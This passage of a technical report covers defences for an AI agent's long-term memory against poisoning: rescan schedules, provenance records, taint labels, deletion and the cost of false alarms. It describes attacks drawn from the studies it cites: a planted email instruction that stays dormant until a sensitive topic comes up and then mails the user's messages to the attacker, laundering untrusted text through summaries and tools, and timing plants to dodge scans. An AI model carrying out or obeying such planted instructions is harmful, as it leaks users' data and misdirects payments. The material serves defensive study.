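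This rule alone isn't enough for poisoned records. If the administrator instead blocks the account at 11:00, a 10:30 copy of the list satisfies the rule because it is newer than the record, but it doesn't contain the block. The information behind a verdict must therefore be at least as recent as the latest change to the text, the checker, the policy or the source's standing. A verdict is dated by when that information was current, so a check that runs at 10:05 with the 09:55 list produces a 09:55 verdict.

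### How antivirus and email services scan again

Antivirus designers face a similar choice, since scanning every file at every use would slow a computer down. Apple's *Understand how XProtect works* lists three events that make macOS scan an app for known malware: its first launch, a change to the app, and an update to the signatures, which are the patterns the scanner looks for. A note on the same page mentions only the first two, so it is unclear how thoroughly macOS rescans old apps after a signature update. Macs check for new signatures once a day by default.

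Kaspersky's products account for three of the four dependencies. They save a checksum of each scanned file, which no longer matches if the file changes. According to Kaspersky's *Using scan technologies*, the decision to skip a file also depends on the release date of the malware database (the checker's version), the date of the last scan, and any changes to the scan settings (the policy). The fourth dependency, the source's standing, matters less for a program file because the harm is in the code, whoever sent it.

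Trend Micro clears some or all of its saved results on Macs whenever it updates the scan engine or the patterns. It keeps a separate list of files that it trusts more, either because several successive versions of the patterns found them clean or because they haven't changed for a long time. The operator of a memory store could reasonably adopt the first criterion, since a record that has passed three different detectors deserves more trust than one that has passed only one. The second would be dangerous, because a dormant poisoned record is designed to stay unchanged for weeks and would become more trusted as a result.

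Trend Micro also lets administrators set a number of days after which a "threat-free" result expires and the program scans the file again. This covers changes that nobody reported, but many of the scans are unnecessary.

Email services can remove messages after delivery. Microsoft's version, zero-hour auto purge, follows updates to spam and malware signatures and acts on messages already in people's mailboxes, including ones that were harmless when they arrived and became dangerous later. It searches only the last 48 hours of delivered email.

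A 48-hour limit may suit email, which most people read soon after it arrives. In the company assistant, it would cover only the newest 2,000 records, or 2% of the store, and would miss the forged email from three weeks ago. Purging an email also doesn't remove a note that the assistant has already made from it, so each purge should trigger a check of every record that came from that message. The company would have to set up this check itself, because users receive no notice of a purge. Administrators can find purged messages in Microsoft's mail-flow report and its threat-tracking tool.

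Microsoft scans links in email before delivery and again when somebody clicks them, in case the page behind the link has changed. In one of Microsoft's examples, an IT department leaves links in their original form and relies on the email program to request the second check. An employee whose program can't do this clicks a link that became malicious after delivery, and nothing stops the attack. The assistant is exposed in the same way if some of its tools read the store without the retrieval-time check.

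Someone also has to decide what happens if a check fails to complete. In Office documents, a link can still open if Microsoft's scan cannot finish, although the desktop programs warn the user first. That may be acceptable for opening a web page, but an assistant about to make a payment should wait until the check works again.

### When the scanner is a language model

A traditional malware signature gives the same result each time on the same file, but a language model may classify the same text differently from one run to the next. This affects whether repeated checks help.

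Suppose a judge lets a particular poisoned record through 10% of the time, and the assistant retrieves the record ten times. There are three ways to run the checks:

| Rule | Chance that the record reaches the model at least once | Average number of times it does |
|---|---|---|
| Check once and reuse the verdict | 10% | 1 |
| Check every time, and drop the record only from the current batch | 65% | 1 |
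| Check every time, and quarantine the record after the first failure | 10% | 0.11 |

Fresh checks without quarantine are the worst choice if the attack has to work only once. Quarantine after the first failure is the best rule against poison, but it also removes good records. If the judge wrongly flags a legitimate record 5% of the time and its errors are independent, the record has about a 40% chance of being quarantined within ten checks. So a failed check should probably keep the record away from the model only until a person or a more careful checker has reviewed it.

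It can also be hard to know which version of a model produced a verdict, because companies often request a hosted model by a general name and the provider may change the model behind that name. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested how often models skip an important check. Claude Sonnet 5 skipped it 24% of the time in one run and 64% in another under the same name, and Nakayashiki could not tell whether the provider had changed something or the difference was due to chance. A company should therefore record the judge's prompt with each verdict, along with the dated model version where the provider offers one. It can also run the judge on a fixed set of test records each day and discard old verdicts if the results shift.

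Lists of known bad hashes work poorly for text because an attacker can easily reword a poisoned note, and the new version's hash won't match. Apple similarly explains that its pattern rules can find file variants that a specific hash would miss. Revoking a source is more useful for text, since the attacker then needs a new account or another way in.

For a plausible false fact, such as a forged bank account number, useful triggers for a new scan are a change in the supplier register, a complaint from the supplier, or news that someone has hijacked an account. These are more useful than a better detector, which doesn't help much with such facts.

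### What each schedule costs and how long poison waits

Suppose the company compares four plans for checking records individually. In the cached plan, the assistant checks each record when it enters the store, and again the first time it is retrieved after a change to the text, the checker, the policy or the source's standing.

| Plan | Checks a day | How long a pass from an old detector stays in use |
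|---|---|---|
| At the write only | 1,000 | Indefinitely |
| At every read | 20,000 | Not at all |
| Full re-scan every night | 100,000 | Up to a day |
| Cached, on a day with no such changes | 1,000 | Not at all |
| Cached, on the first day of a new detector | About 19,100 | Not at all |

The last figure is based on the assumption that all records are equally likely to be retrieved. In a day with 20,000 retrievals, the assistant then retrieves 100,000 × (1 − e^−0.2), or about 18,100, different records at least once. Each needs a new check, as do the 1,000 new arrivals. On the second day, about 14,800 of the old records are retrieved for the first time, and the number keeps falling after that. If the company installs a new detector once a month, the cached plan averages about 4,300 checks a day, roughly a fifth as many as checking every read.

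If the detector changes every day, as antivirus signatures do, the cached verdicts expire daily and the cache saves only about 5%. The cache is more useful when some records are retrieved much more often than others, as they are in practice. If all the retrievals fell on 10,000 records, the first day with a new detector would require only about 8,600 checks of old records. A company that updates its detector daily could also test which kinds of record the update affects and discard only the verdicts on those.

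The nightly re-scan needs the most checks by far, and most of them cover records that nobody will retrieve the next day. An unread record does no harm, so a check at the first read protects the assistant as well as the nightly re-scan does, if both use the same checker. The check also has to cover reads by the memory software itself during updates and consolidation, because otherwise poison can pass into a new record before any employee asks a question.

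The company may still want a full re-scan after a serious incident to see how far the poison has spread. The company could also check popular records ahead of time so that employees don't have to wait.

A poisoned record that arrives at a random time waits, on average, half the interval between scheduled scans before it is checked. An attacker who knows the schedule can plant it just after a scan and get nearly the full interval, much as front-running exploits a known copying time. With a nightly scan, those waits are 12 hours and almost 24, during which the assistant answers about 1,000 and 2,000 queries if they come in evenly. Scanning every six hours would cut both waits to a quarter, but it would take 400,000 checks a day.

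A random schedule helps at no extra cost. Suppose the company runs one scan a day at a time chosen at random, and the attacker can't observe it. If x is the fraction of the day that has passed when the attacker plants the record, the average wait in days is

1/2 + x(1 − x)/2.

The longest average wait an attacker can get is now 15 hours, by adding a record in the middle of the day, down from almost 24. For a record that arrives at a random time, the average wait rises only slightly, from 12 hours to 14.

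This works only if attackers can't detect the scans. If the scanner opens links in the records, an attacker who runs one of the linked pages can see the visit. If that scan ran at the very start of the day, the attacker has 36 hours on average before the next one.

### Agents that trust outdated memories

An agent could also decide for itself which memories need another check. Nakayashiki tested this in August 2026 in experiments on sixteen language models. The agent inherited six short memories, each linked to its source record, and could open the records behind only two of them before making a decision. One memory warned against a discount that had driven customers away. A record newer than the memory had withdrawn that warning.

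The agents opened that memory's source in only about one case in five. Their decisions followed the outdated warning 75 to 77% of the time in the main run, a repeat of it, and a test in a different business setting. In the first two runs, they followed the newer record in all 69 cases where they found it, so they weren't ignoring corrections.

Nakayashiki then used one of the two checks to open the critical record for the agent. In the main run, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across the three runs, the gain was between 61 and 74 percentage points. A real system wouldn't know in advance which record was critical, so this shows how much better results could be if the system chose the right record to check, but not how to choose it.

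Showing the agents the date of the latest source record next to each memory had no clear effect on the share that opened the critical record (−4 points, 95% interval −11 to +3). A one-sentence rule telling the agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the options raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. The test favoured this rule, though, because the outdated memory was one of only three that stated a limit, and the agent could check two.

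The agents also did better when they could open more sources. They chose the critical one 89% of the time when they could open four of the six, compared with 17% when they could open two. The company assistant retrieves ten records per query, and if it can trace only one or two of them, it shouldn't rely on the model to pick the right ones. The archive in the experiment already contained the link from the old record to the new one. If the store had used that link to update the memory or mark it as outdated, the agent wouldn't have needed to find the correction itself.

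Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, place the check at a particular moment, when an agent rejoins a team after a break. In their tests, one agent leaves, four others change the shared work, and the first one returns with its old memories. TRACE saves a copy of the agent's view of the work when it leaves. On its return, the system does the following:

1. It removes memories that a later entry has explicitly replaced or revoked, and those whose validity period has ended.
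2. A broad search picks out later events that might undermine a remaining memory without mentioning it. For example, a change of destination makes an old train recommendation useless.
3. A model examines each such pair and decides whether the event really invalidates the memory for the current task.
4. The system checks each surviving memory for permission, date, relevance to the task and a recorded source, then gives the agent a limited selection that covers its open obligations.

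TRACE had no consistent advantage on Memora, a benchmark in which updates explicitly replace old information. With the Qwen model, for example, it scored 65.2% overall, compared with 66.2% for MemTX and 72.4% for starting with an empty memory. An ordinary store can handle explicit replacements if it keeps the links between old and new entries.

The results were very different on the part of the STALE benchmark where the invalidation is only implied, so hashes and version numbers can't detect it. TRACE beat the best simpler method by 22 percentage points with Qwen, 19 with Gemini and 28 with DeepSeek, using about 2.3 times as many tokens. When Xiong and colleagues removed the search for implied conflicts, the Qwen score fell from 52% to 27%.

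In a smaller comparison using Qwen, however, TRACE's check at the return was less accurate than CUPMem, which works out the consequences of new information as it enters the store. CUPMem scored 81% against TRACE's 59%, but used four times as many tokens. TRACE's score also fell after long absences, from 73% in the early group of episodes to 43% in the late one. For the company assistant, these results suggest looking for implied conflicts when important new information arrives, such as notice of a merger between suppliers, and keeping the number of changes in each review small.

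Both studies are about staleness, and neither includes an attacker. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the newer record is correct by design. But an attacker can supply a newer record that is false, and a system that looks for outdated memories may then discard the genuine one. PLACE's eligibility rules carry the same risk. TRACE requires each memory to have a recorded source, but this doesn't establish that the source is accurate. The company should therefore check a record that cancels another at least as carefully as it checked the original.

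## What must be recorded at the write for later checks and repairs to work?

The forged note in the company assistant's memory doesn't include the email address it came from. Unless the memory software saved that address when it wrote the note, no later check can reliably recover it from the text.

### How a record loses its origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which outside content can come to look trustworthy, and calls them laundering:

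- The agent summarises an email or web page in its own words and saves the summary as its own note.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker wrote, as when the company's ticket system returns a complaint from an outsider.
- Several planted records agree with each other, and the agent treats them as independent confirmation.

Louck tested five set-ups on eight language models, using scenarios in which a poisoned memory pushes the agent towards an action such as a payment. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through.

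| What the defence relies on | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| A score for how trustworthy the text looks | 0% | 68% |
| Links showing which records a record came from | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that last for one session only | 84% | 68% |
| The origin recorded at the write | 0% | 0% |

Scoring the text stopped every direct attack but didn't help against laundering. In a smaller test, Louck had a model rate each memory from 0 to 100 for malice and tried different blocking thresholds. The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. The strictest threshold that allowed every legitimate action let 26% of attacks succeed.

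The zeros in the last row depend on the assumption that the system always identifies the channel correctly. They therefore test Louck's rule for using origins, and give little evidence of how well a company could record those origins.

### What to record

Six fields cover most of what later checks and repairs need.

| Field | For the forged note | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The supplier's email account | Finding every record from that account after a break-in |
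| Channel | An email the assistant read during an inbox check | Telling an employee's instruction from text the assistant merely read |
| Time | When the email arrived and when the assistant wrote the note | Narrowing a search to the period of a break-in, and testing whether a block list is recent enough |
| Content hash | Fingerprints of the note and the original email | Detecting later edits to either |
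| Checker version | The judge's prompt and dated model version | Discarding the verdicts of a faulty checker and keeping the rest |
| Parent records | The email, and any older notes in the prompt at the time | Finding everything that came from a bad record |

A hash can't be turned back into text, so the company also has to keep the email to compare its meaning with the note's.

The system must take the source and channel from the connection that delivered the content, because anyone can write a false name into the text, as the Ask Astro audit showed. The recorded channel must also be specific enough to serve as a warning. Text from a "Summarize with AI" link should be recorded as "prefilled by a link", because "user input" would be accurate but misleading.

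Software has to fill in these fields, since people are seldom involved in a write. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation.

*MemLineage* specifies a record format with most of these fields. Each record lists its writer, parents, trust level and time, along with hashes of the source material and of the prompt at the moment of writing. The format has no field for the checker's version, so a company that wants to reuse verdicts would need to add one.

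Each record also carries a digital signature, so the store can reject records from unregistered writers. But when the agent summarises a malicious page, its signature on the summary is genuine. In *MemLineage*'s tests, signatures alone stopped records from an unregistered writer but failed against both attacks in which the agent had signed the poisoned record.

These fields should be stored outside the text that the memory software rewrites. Louck kept them in a separate append-only log and ran the system with Mem0. The undefended agent acted on the poisoned content in half of the 96 episodes, and the protected agent never did.

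Some records also need an expiry date. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier document with a payment procedure valid until 30 June. If the memory keeps the payment details but drops the date, the agent will apply the procedure to an invoice in July.

Finally, a record needs a status, such as "awaiting validation" or "live". Most of the validation works in Ding and colleagues' survey filter records at retrieval and have no separate step for admitting them. An ordinary vector database has no such step either, so whatever the agent writes is available immediately. Even a complete set of fields won't stop a poisoned record at the write unless a check reads them before the record goes live.

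### Labels that follow the data

Recording where data came from protects later actions only if the record survives when the data is summarised. Information-flow control preserves the record by attaching a label to the data and passing it on to everything derived from that data. The label then limits what the agent may do.

*MemLineage* uses labels from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). The label of a new record c is

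trust(c) = max trust(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ.

The weight w(p, c) estimates how much the parent p influenced c, on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ is a threshold. Higher labels are less safe, so c gets the label of its least trusted influential parent. If the assistant combines an employee's instruction (labeled 0) with a supplier's email (labeled 3), the resulting note is labeled 3.

The weights are hard to get right. The simplest method gives every record in the prompt a weight of 1, which catches every parent there but also labels notes that the untrusted text barely affected. A language model can estimate the influence more precisely, but it may miss a link. *MemLineage* tests a case where the estimate starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each further summary. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would catch the first four links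 and miss the fifth.

One miss can be enough for a poisoned record to pass as trusted, because *MemLineage* trusts any record with no influential parents. When Louck tried the opposite default, distrusting such records, on a similar system, the success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero. However, 74% of attacks through trusted tools still worked, and the system blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was unclear.

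Louck's own design labels a tool's output according to its inputs, so passing untrusted text through a trusted tool gives an untrusted result. A payment to an account number from an untrusted record needs confirmation from two independent trusted parties, or a one-time approval from the user. The user's approval covers one exact payment, so changing the account afterwards cancels the approval.

A trusted source can still be wrong. A supplier can mistype its own account number, and the record would have perfect provenance. Hijacked sources are a bigger danger. Louck argues that requiring two parties limits the damage from one compromised channel, but the published procedure requires two only when an untrusted record supports the payment. If an attacker takes over the supplier register, the false account number arrives with a trusted label and the payment goes through without a second party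 confirming it. The company would do better to require a second confirmation for every change of bank details, whatever its label.

### What the restrictions cost in Trojan Hippo

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how well four defences, including information-flow labels, protect an email assistant and how much they reduce its usefulness. In the attack, a single email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory. The instruction stays dormant until the user mentions a sensitive topic, such as tax or health, and then makes the assistant email the user's message to the attacker. The researchers automatically refined the emails against each combination of memory and defence, and ran 100 harmless sessions between planting the instruction and triggering it.

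The defences work as follows:

- **User messages only.** The memory stores what the user typed and leaves out the assistant's replies and anything its tools returned.
- **No writes after reading email.** Once a session has opened the inbox, it can't add to memory.
- **Short records.** Each record can hold at most 80 characters, which makes it hard to fit in both the trigger and the instruction.
- **Information-flow labels.** A session that reads email becomes tainted, and so does every record it writes. Retrieving such a record taints the later session, and a tainted session can't send email.

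The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with four types of memory: a list of notes, Mem0, a searchable index of past chats, and past chats kept in the prompt. Each cell shows the attack's success rate, then the average success rate on seven kinds of harmless task, both as percentages.

| Defence | List of notes | Mem0 | Chat index | Chats in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 74 | 80 / 94 | 85 / 99 | 100 / 86 |
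| User messages only | Not tested | 10 / 76 | 5 / 89 | 5 / 75 |
| No writes after reading email | 0 / 54 | 5 / 66 | 5 / 71 | 0 / 57 |
| Short records | 85 / 59 | 20 / 79 | 30 / 89 | Not tested |
| Information-flow labels | 0 / 51 | 0 / 65 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 57 |

Each attack figure comes from 20 cases (five topics with four test cases each), so 5% is a single success. One attack on Gemini succeeded even with no long-term memory, perhaps because the email was still in the inbox, so some of the remaining 5% figures may be unrelated to memory. With GPT-5-mini, every defence reduced the attack's success rate to zero except the length limit, which left it at 15% on the chat index.

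The length limit is the weakest defence. It made the list of notes less useful and stopped no additional attacks on Gemini, because the attacker found a shorter wording. The zeros for information-flow labels are more reliable than 20 cases alone could show, because Piet and colleagues prove that a tainted session can't send anything. The proof holds only if the list of tools that return untrusted content is complete.

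On the chat index, the ban on writing and the labels both scored 71% for usefulness because each made two of the seven kinds of task impossible. Under the ban, the assistant couldn't remember anything from a session in which it had read email. The labels let it remember, but it couldn't read an email and then answer it. That restriction would hardly affect an assistant that only sorts mail, but it would make one that writes replies nearly useless.

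Storing only user messages reduced Gemini's success at a different task, recalling its own earlier answers from the chat index, from 95% to 25%.

Session-wide labels also tend to spread. Suppose 5% of the company assistant's records carry the untrusted label. If labels are independent, a query that retrieves ten records has a 40% chance of including at least one labelled record. Every note written in that session then gets the label too. Once 20% of the records carry it, 89% of queries retrieve at least one, and the assistant can hardly act without asking someone.

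Labelling each value separately slows the spread of untrusted labels. Louck's check depends only on where the account number came from, so an untrusted delivery note in the same batch doesn't block the payment. The company also needs a way to clear a value's label after a person has confirmed the value.

### One poisoned record and its descendants

Suppose nobody catches the forged note in time. The assistant uses it in a session about the March invoice, and the false account number spreads.

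| Record | How it arose | If someone deletes only the original note |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | The assistant read the forged email | Gone |
| Session summary | The assistant summarised that session | Still gives the false account |
| Saved procedure | After an employee approved the payment, the assistant saved the steps for paying this supplier | Can send April's payment to the same account without retrieving the note |
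| Purchasing agent's notes | A second agent read the summary and copied the account into its own memory | Untouched, because they are in a different store |

The email is still in the inbox too, so the assistant could read it again and recreate the note.

If every record lists its parents, an administrator can start from the original note and follow the links forward to all three descendants. This works across the two agents only if the purchasing agent records where it got the account number. Without parent links, the administrator could search for the account number but would miss a note such as "use the bank details the supplier sent in March".

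Deleting the descendants may not undo all the harm. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, an agent kept deriving new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it.

Following every link can also delete a lot of good memory. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a deletion system that records everything visible to the memory writer as a parent of the new memory. When the writer summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73% of the derived memories, and the score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it worked through four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

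The amount of text in the prompt at the write determines how precise a repair can be months later. If the assistant must summarise long sessions, the company should keep the original messages so it can rebuild the erased summaries without the poisoned message.

### Repairs that remove good memories

*MemSecBench*, published in July 2026, tests whether agents can clean up their own memory. Each of its 310 cases plants malicious content during an ordinary task. The researchers then make two copies of the poisoned memory. With one copy, the agent gets a later task that could trigger the harm. With the other, it gets a general request to repair its memory, with no hint about which record is bad.

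Chen and colleagues ran the cases on 24 combinations of two agent frameworks, four memory systems and three language models. On average, the malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. Agents recalled it in 76.1%, it influenced their decisions in 53.7%, and they completed the whole attack in 50.3%. The largest drop was between recall and influence, which gives some reason to hope that checks at that point can work.

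The repairs were often clumsy. Here are the outcomes for the cases in which the poison had reached memory:

| | All required legitimate memories kept | Some lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poison removed | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| Poison still there | 6.4% | 7.3% |

The success rate would be 86.3% if it counted only removals, but about a third of those repairs also damaged legitimate memory. The company assistant, for example, might lose the supplier's real account number along with the false one.

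No memory system was reliably best. GPT-5.5 with the A-MEM memory system repaired 93% of the poisoned cases in OpenClaw but only 24% in Hermes. Each combination ran every case once, and the model that judged the results agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. Small differences are therefore weak evidence, but a gap of 69 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

The agents also had to find the poison themselves. An administrator who knows the bad source and can follow parent links starts with a list of suspect records. That list should make it easier to leave the good records alone, though *MemSecBench* doesn't measure how much it helps.

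### Restoring an earlier version

The company could instead restore a snapshot of the store from before the forged email. This requires no parent links, but it would discard three weeks of work, or about 21,000 records. It might also bring back records that employees have since deleted. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored store to apply all later deletions and access changes.

Restoring a snapshot doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already made. Ding and colleagues warn that it may even cause a second payment, because an agent that resumes from an old state can send a slightly different request that the bank treats as new. To prevent this, the system needs a log of completed actions that isn't erased by the restoration. If each entry also lists the records the agent used to decide on the action, the company can find every payment that relied on the forged note.

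Only 27 of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey include any kind of rollback. The 27 include systems that can only restore their own memory, which is easier than reversing a payment.

A log that nobody can alter can also conflict with deletion, because it keeps any personal data it contains. *MemLineage* addresses part of this problem by logging only hashes. A deletion adds a signed entry with the reason and leaves the old hash in place, so the company could erase the text and still show that a record once existed.

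### Checking that the deletion worked

Ding et al. and Lin et al. both identify the lack of checks after deletion as a major gap. Many "forgetting" systems only lower a record's rank, so the right query can still retrieve it. Even when a system deletes the record, its content can remain in summaries, search indexes, plans in progress and shared copies.

Lin and colleagues propose a measurable standard for deletion. Before the test, the evaluator chooses a set of questions, decides which parts of the system to include, and sets a limit ε. The deletion passes if the probability that a question exposes the deleted content is at most ε. The questions should include direct requests, paraphrases, related topics and conversations over several turns.

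A test of deletion also needs a comparison, because a model may guess the deleted information or get it from another source. *AfterDeleteBench*, one of the benchmarks that Lin and colleagues describe, compares a system that received information and deleted it with an identical one that never had it. Another, *MemCut*, tests what ordinary retrieval returns and, separately, what a model can reconstruct when researchers give it the surviving records directly. The second test matters because a record that searches no longer return could reappear if the search method changes.

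For the forged note, the company should ask both agents for the supplier's bank details in several wordings. It should also run a test payment that stops before any money moves, because the saved procedure might use the false account number even if neither agent mentions it in an answer.

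## What do the checks cost when nobody is attacking?

The forged note was one of 100,000 records in the company assistant's store, and nearly all the others are legitimate. The checks run on every record, so even without an attacker they use compute, slow down answers and sometimes remove a good record. Many evaluations leave these effects out. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences for retrieval systems and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the setting the defence would use in practice.

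### Four defences on ordinary conversation

Bhowmik tested the defences with no attack under way. The agent ran on one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, kept its memories in Mem0 and retrieved ten of them for each question. Only the defence changed between conditions. Bhowmik used 255 questions and the first 150 turns of five conversations from LoCoMo, a public set of long conversations with questions about them. Each condition was run three times because the results vary a little from run to run.

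Three of the defences run when a turn is written to memory. Sanitisation searches each turn for eight patterns typical of injected instructions. The provenance check blocks any turn that didn't come from the user. The anomaly check sends each turn, with the speaker's name, to the agent's own model and blocks the turn if the model labels it suspicious. The fourth runs at retrieval, where the same model separately labels each of the ten memories "trust" or "drop". Bhowmik calls this a reranker, although it only removes memories.

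The false quarantine rate is the share of checks on legitimate content that end in blocking or dropping it. Nobody had planted poisoned content in these conversations, so every block or drop counts towards the rate.

| Defence | False quarantine rate | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0% | 0% | +0.7 (includes zero) |
| Provenance check | 0% | 0% | +0.8 (includes zero) |
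| Anomaly check | 0.4% | 1.5% | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) |
| Reranker | 2.2% | 3.0% | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) |
| All four together | 0.4% at the write, 1.3% at the read | 4.5% | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) |

No defence detectably lowered accuracy, but the intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points to either side, so a real loss of a point or two could easily have gone unnoticed.

The 4.7-point gain is probably not a benefit of the anomaly check. The check blocked the same three turns in every run, each in a different conversation. Blocking a turn changes what Mem0 extracts from later turns, so the agent was answering from a different memory. Differences in memory alone can change the score a lot. In one conversation, accuracy rose by 9 points under the provenance check, which had blocked nothing.

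The provenance check could not have blocked anything, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. But the company assistant reads suppliers' emails all day, and the same check would block every one.

### Why the read-time check misfired more often

The anomaly check blocked 9 of 2,250 turns, while the reranker dropped 169 of the 7,650 memories it judged. Both used the same model, but the anomaly check could read a whole turn, and ordinary turns seldom look like attacks. The reranker received one short extracted sentence, without the question or the turn the sentence came from. It was also warned that some memories might be planted.

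The reranker also repeated its mistakes, because it judged each memory again at every retrieval. Memories that it dropped at least once were dropped 2.4 times on average. As a result, 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. At that rate, about 300 of the company assistant's 2,000 daily queries would be missing at least one record, and the employee would have no way of knowing.

An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the drops without seeing how the answers had turned out. Bhowmik decided the four cases the annotator was unsure about. Only 2 of the 50 drops were at all justified by the memory's content. Of the other 48, 22 removed a memory that had nothing to do with the question and 26 removed a relevant one. In only 3 of those 26 cases, the agent got a question wrong that it had answered correctly without the defence. A check can therefore withhold evidence from one question in seven while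 accuracy appears unchanged. That accuracy figure is less reassuring for a company, where the missing record might contain the clause that changes a payment date.

Bhowmik cautions that these results don't show that checking late is worse in itself, because the two checks differed in their prompts and inputs as well as their timing. Running the same prompt on the same extracted memories at both points would isolate the effect of timing. To improve the read-time check, Bhowmik suggests giving it the question and the original turn. Nobody has tested this yet, and the longer prompts would use more tokens.

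### A cost that came from a different model

An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. In that version, GPT-4o-mini produced the reranker's verdicts and the answers that followed, while Gemini produced the undefended agent's answers. No calls had failed, and the numbers looked plausible despite this mismatch.

Bhowmik ran GPT-4o-mini with no defence to measure the effect of swapping models. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower than with Gemini, and adding the reranker lowered it by another 1.5, so the change of model accounts for about two-thirds of the reported loss in accuracy. This split is only a best estimate, since neither drop is distinguishable from zero on its own.

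Mem0 also wrote the current date into its extraction prompt, so the day a memory was built could change its contents. When Bhowmik built two memories of the same conversation on different days, they agreed on at most 47 of the 150 turns. If the company compares its assistant the week before and the week after installing a filter, it could mistake such differences for the filter's effect.

### Most alarms are false

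Suppose the company installs the reranker and gets the same false quarantine rate. With 20,000 retrieved records a day, 2.2% is 440 false alarms. Suppose also that 2 of those records are poisoned and that the check catches 90% of poisoned records. Both of these figures are invented. The share of alarms that are real is

dP / (dP + fL),

where P is the number of poisoned records checked, L the number of legitimate ones, d the detection rate and f the false quarantine rate. This gives 1.8 / (1.8 + 440), or about 0.4%. A reviewer would have to go through roughly 245 alarms to find one poisoned record.

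A better detection rate would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the check caught every poisoned record, that share would be only 0.45%. Halving the false quarantine rate would double it.

The company checks 1,000 new records a day at the write, so a false-alarm rate of 0.4% gives 4 false alarms a day. If 2 of the new records are poisoned and the check again catches 90%, about 31% of alarms are real. The 90% figure is probably too high, because the detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught fewer than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary information. If the check catches 40%, the share of real alarms falls to 17%. Two poisoned records a day is also a high assumption. If one arrives each month, a check that catches 90% raises about 130 false alarms for every real one.

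If each alarm takes two minutes to review, the 4 alarms a day at the write take 8 minutes and the 440 at the read take almost 15 hours. But many of the 440 would be repeats. In Bhowmik's runs, the reranker dropped 2.1% of the stored memories at least once, which would be about 2,100 records for the company. If the store saved a reviewer's approval until the record's text changed, the company could clear these records in about five days' worth of reviews and then deal mainly with new alarms. The number of records may be higher than 2,100, because many memories in the experiment never came up for a question.

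### How other defences compare

Kumar and Sahaym ran seven published types of filter on the same search results, using a desktop processor without a graphics card. The search results included planted passages, so the rates could differ on clean traffic.

| Filter | Legitimate documents dropped | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 0.3% | 503 ms |
| Duplicate removal | 3.9% | 0.4 ms |
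| RAGDefender | 5.7% | 19 ms |
| RAGuard | 9.8% | 487 ms |
| DRS | 10.3% | 0.4 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4% | 125 ms |
| Contradiction check | 42.0% | 7,258 ms |

DRS, which looks for documents with unusual vectors, was calibrated to drop 1% of legitimate documents but dropped 10%. In the company assistant, that would mean about 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 200.

False alarms also depend on what people write about. *Utility Under Attack* tested detectors on harmless sentences containing words that often appear in attacks. Two detectors built on the DeBERTa language model flagged 43% of them, compared with about 4% of ordinary text. Aegis's pattern rules flagged 1.5% of the harmless sentences. If a company stores notes on its own security procedures, a detector prone to these false alarms could block a large part of them.

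In the same study, Aegis's write-time screen refused only 109 of 124,462 rounds of ordinary conversation, each because it appeared to contain a password or key. But the screen also accepted all 360 plainly worded false statements planted in the study. A check that hardly ever blocks anything can easily have a low false quarantine rate.

Pan and colleagues found much the same in tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A keyword filter, memory sanitisation and a model judge caused no new errors on clean memories, but they lowered the attacks' success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. Task Shield, which checks that the agent's actions serve the user's task, caused errors on 1.2% of the queries and lowered attack success by 4.5 points. A-MemGuard caused errors on 2.4% and lowered attack success by 8.2 points.

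Accuracy fell more in some tests of document retrieval. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) proposes a filter that drops passages that draw unusually concentrated attention from the model, and reports an average accuracy loss of 4 to 6% on clean questions. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the filter lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 59.3%. Two methods that combine separate answers, one by keywords and the other by tokens, lowered it to 56.0% and 50.3%, respectively.

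Asking the assistant to be careful about what it saves seems to interfere little with normal use, at least in the easiest case, when a user directly asks it to remember something. Pulipaka and colleagues sent 70 such requests to models with hardened instructions, and every model called its memory tool at least 98.6% of the time. In 40 cases, though, the saved text differed from the request. The test didn't cover useful facts that the assistant should save without being asked.

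### When the answer comes from an untrusted source

The largest loss came from a method that doesn't block anything. Aegis ranks retrieved records by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trust level of the channel they came through. In the stronger of two settings that *Utility Under Attack* tested, similarity has a weight of 0.45 and trust a weight of 0.35. Internal records have a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted ones 0, so an untrusted record starts 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points behind. To catch up, its similarity to the question must be higher by

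0.245 / 0.45 ≈ 0.54.

Similarity can't exceed 1, so once internal records with a similarity above about 0.46 fill the available places, no untrusted record can get in, even one that answers the question perfectly.

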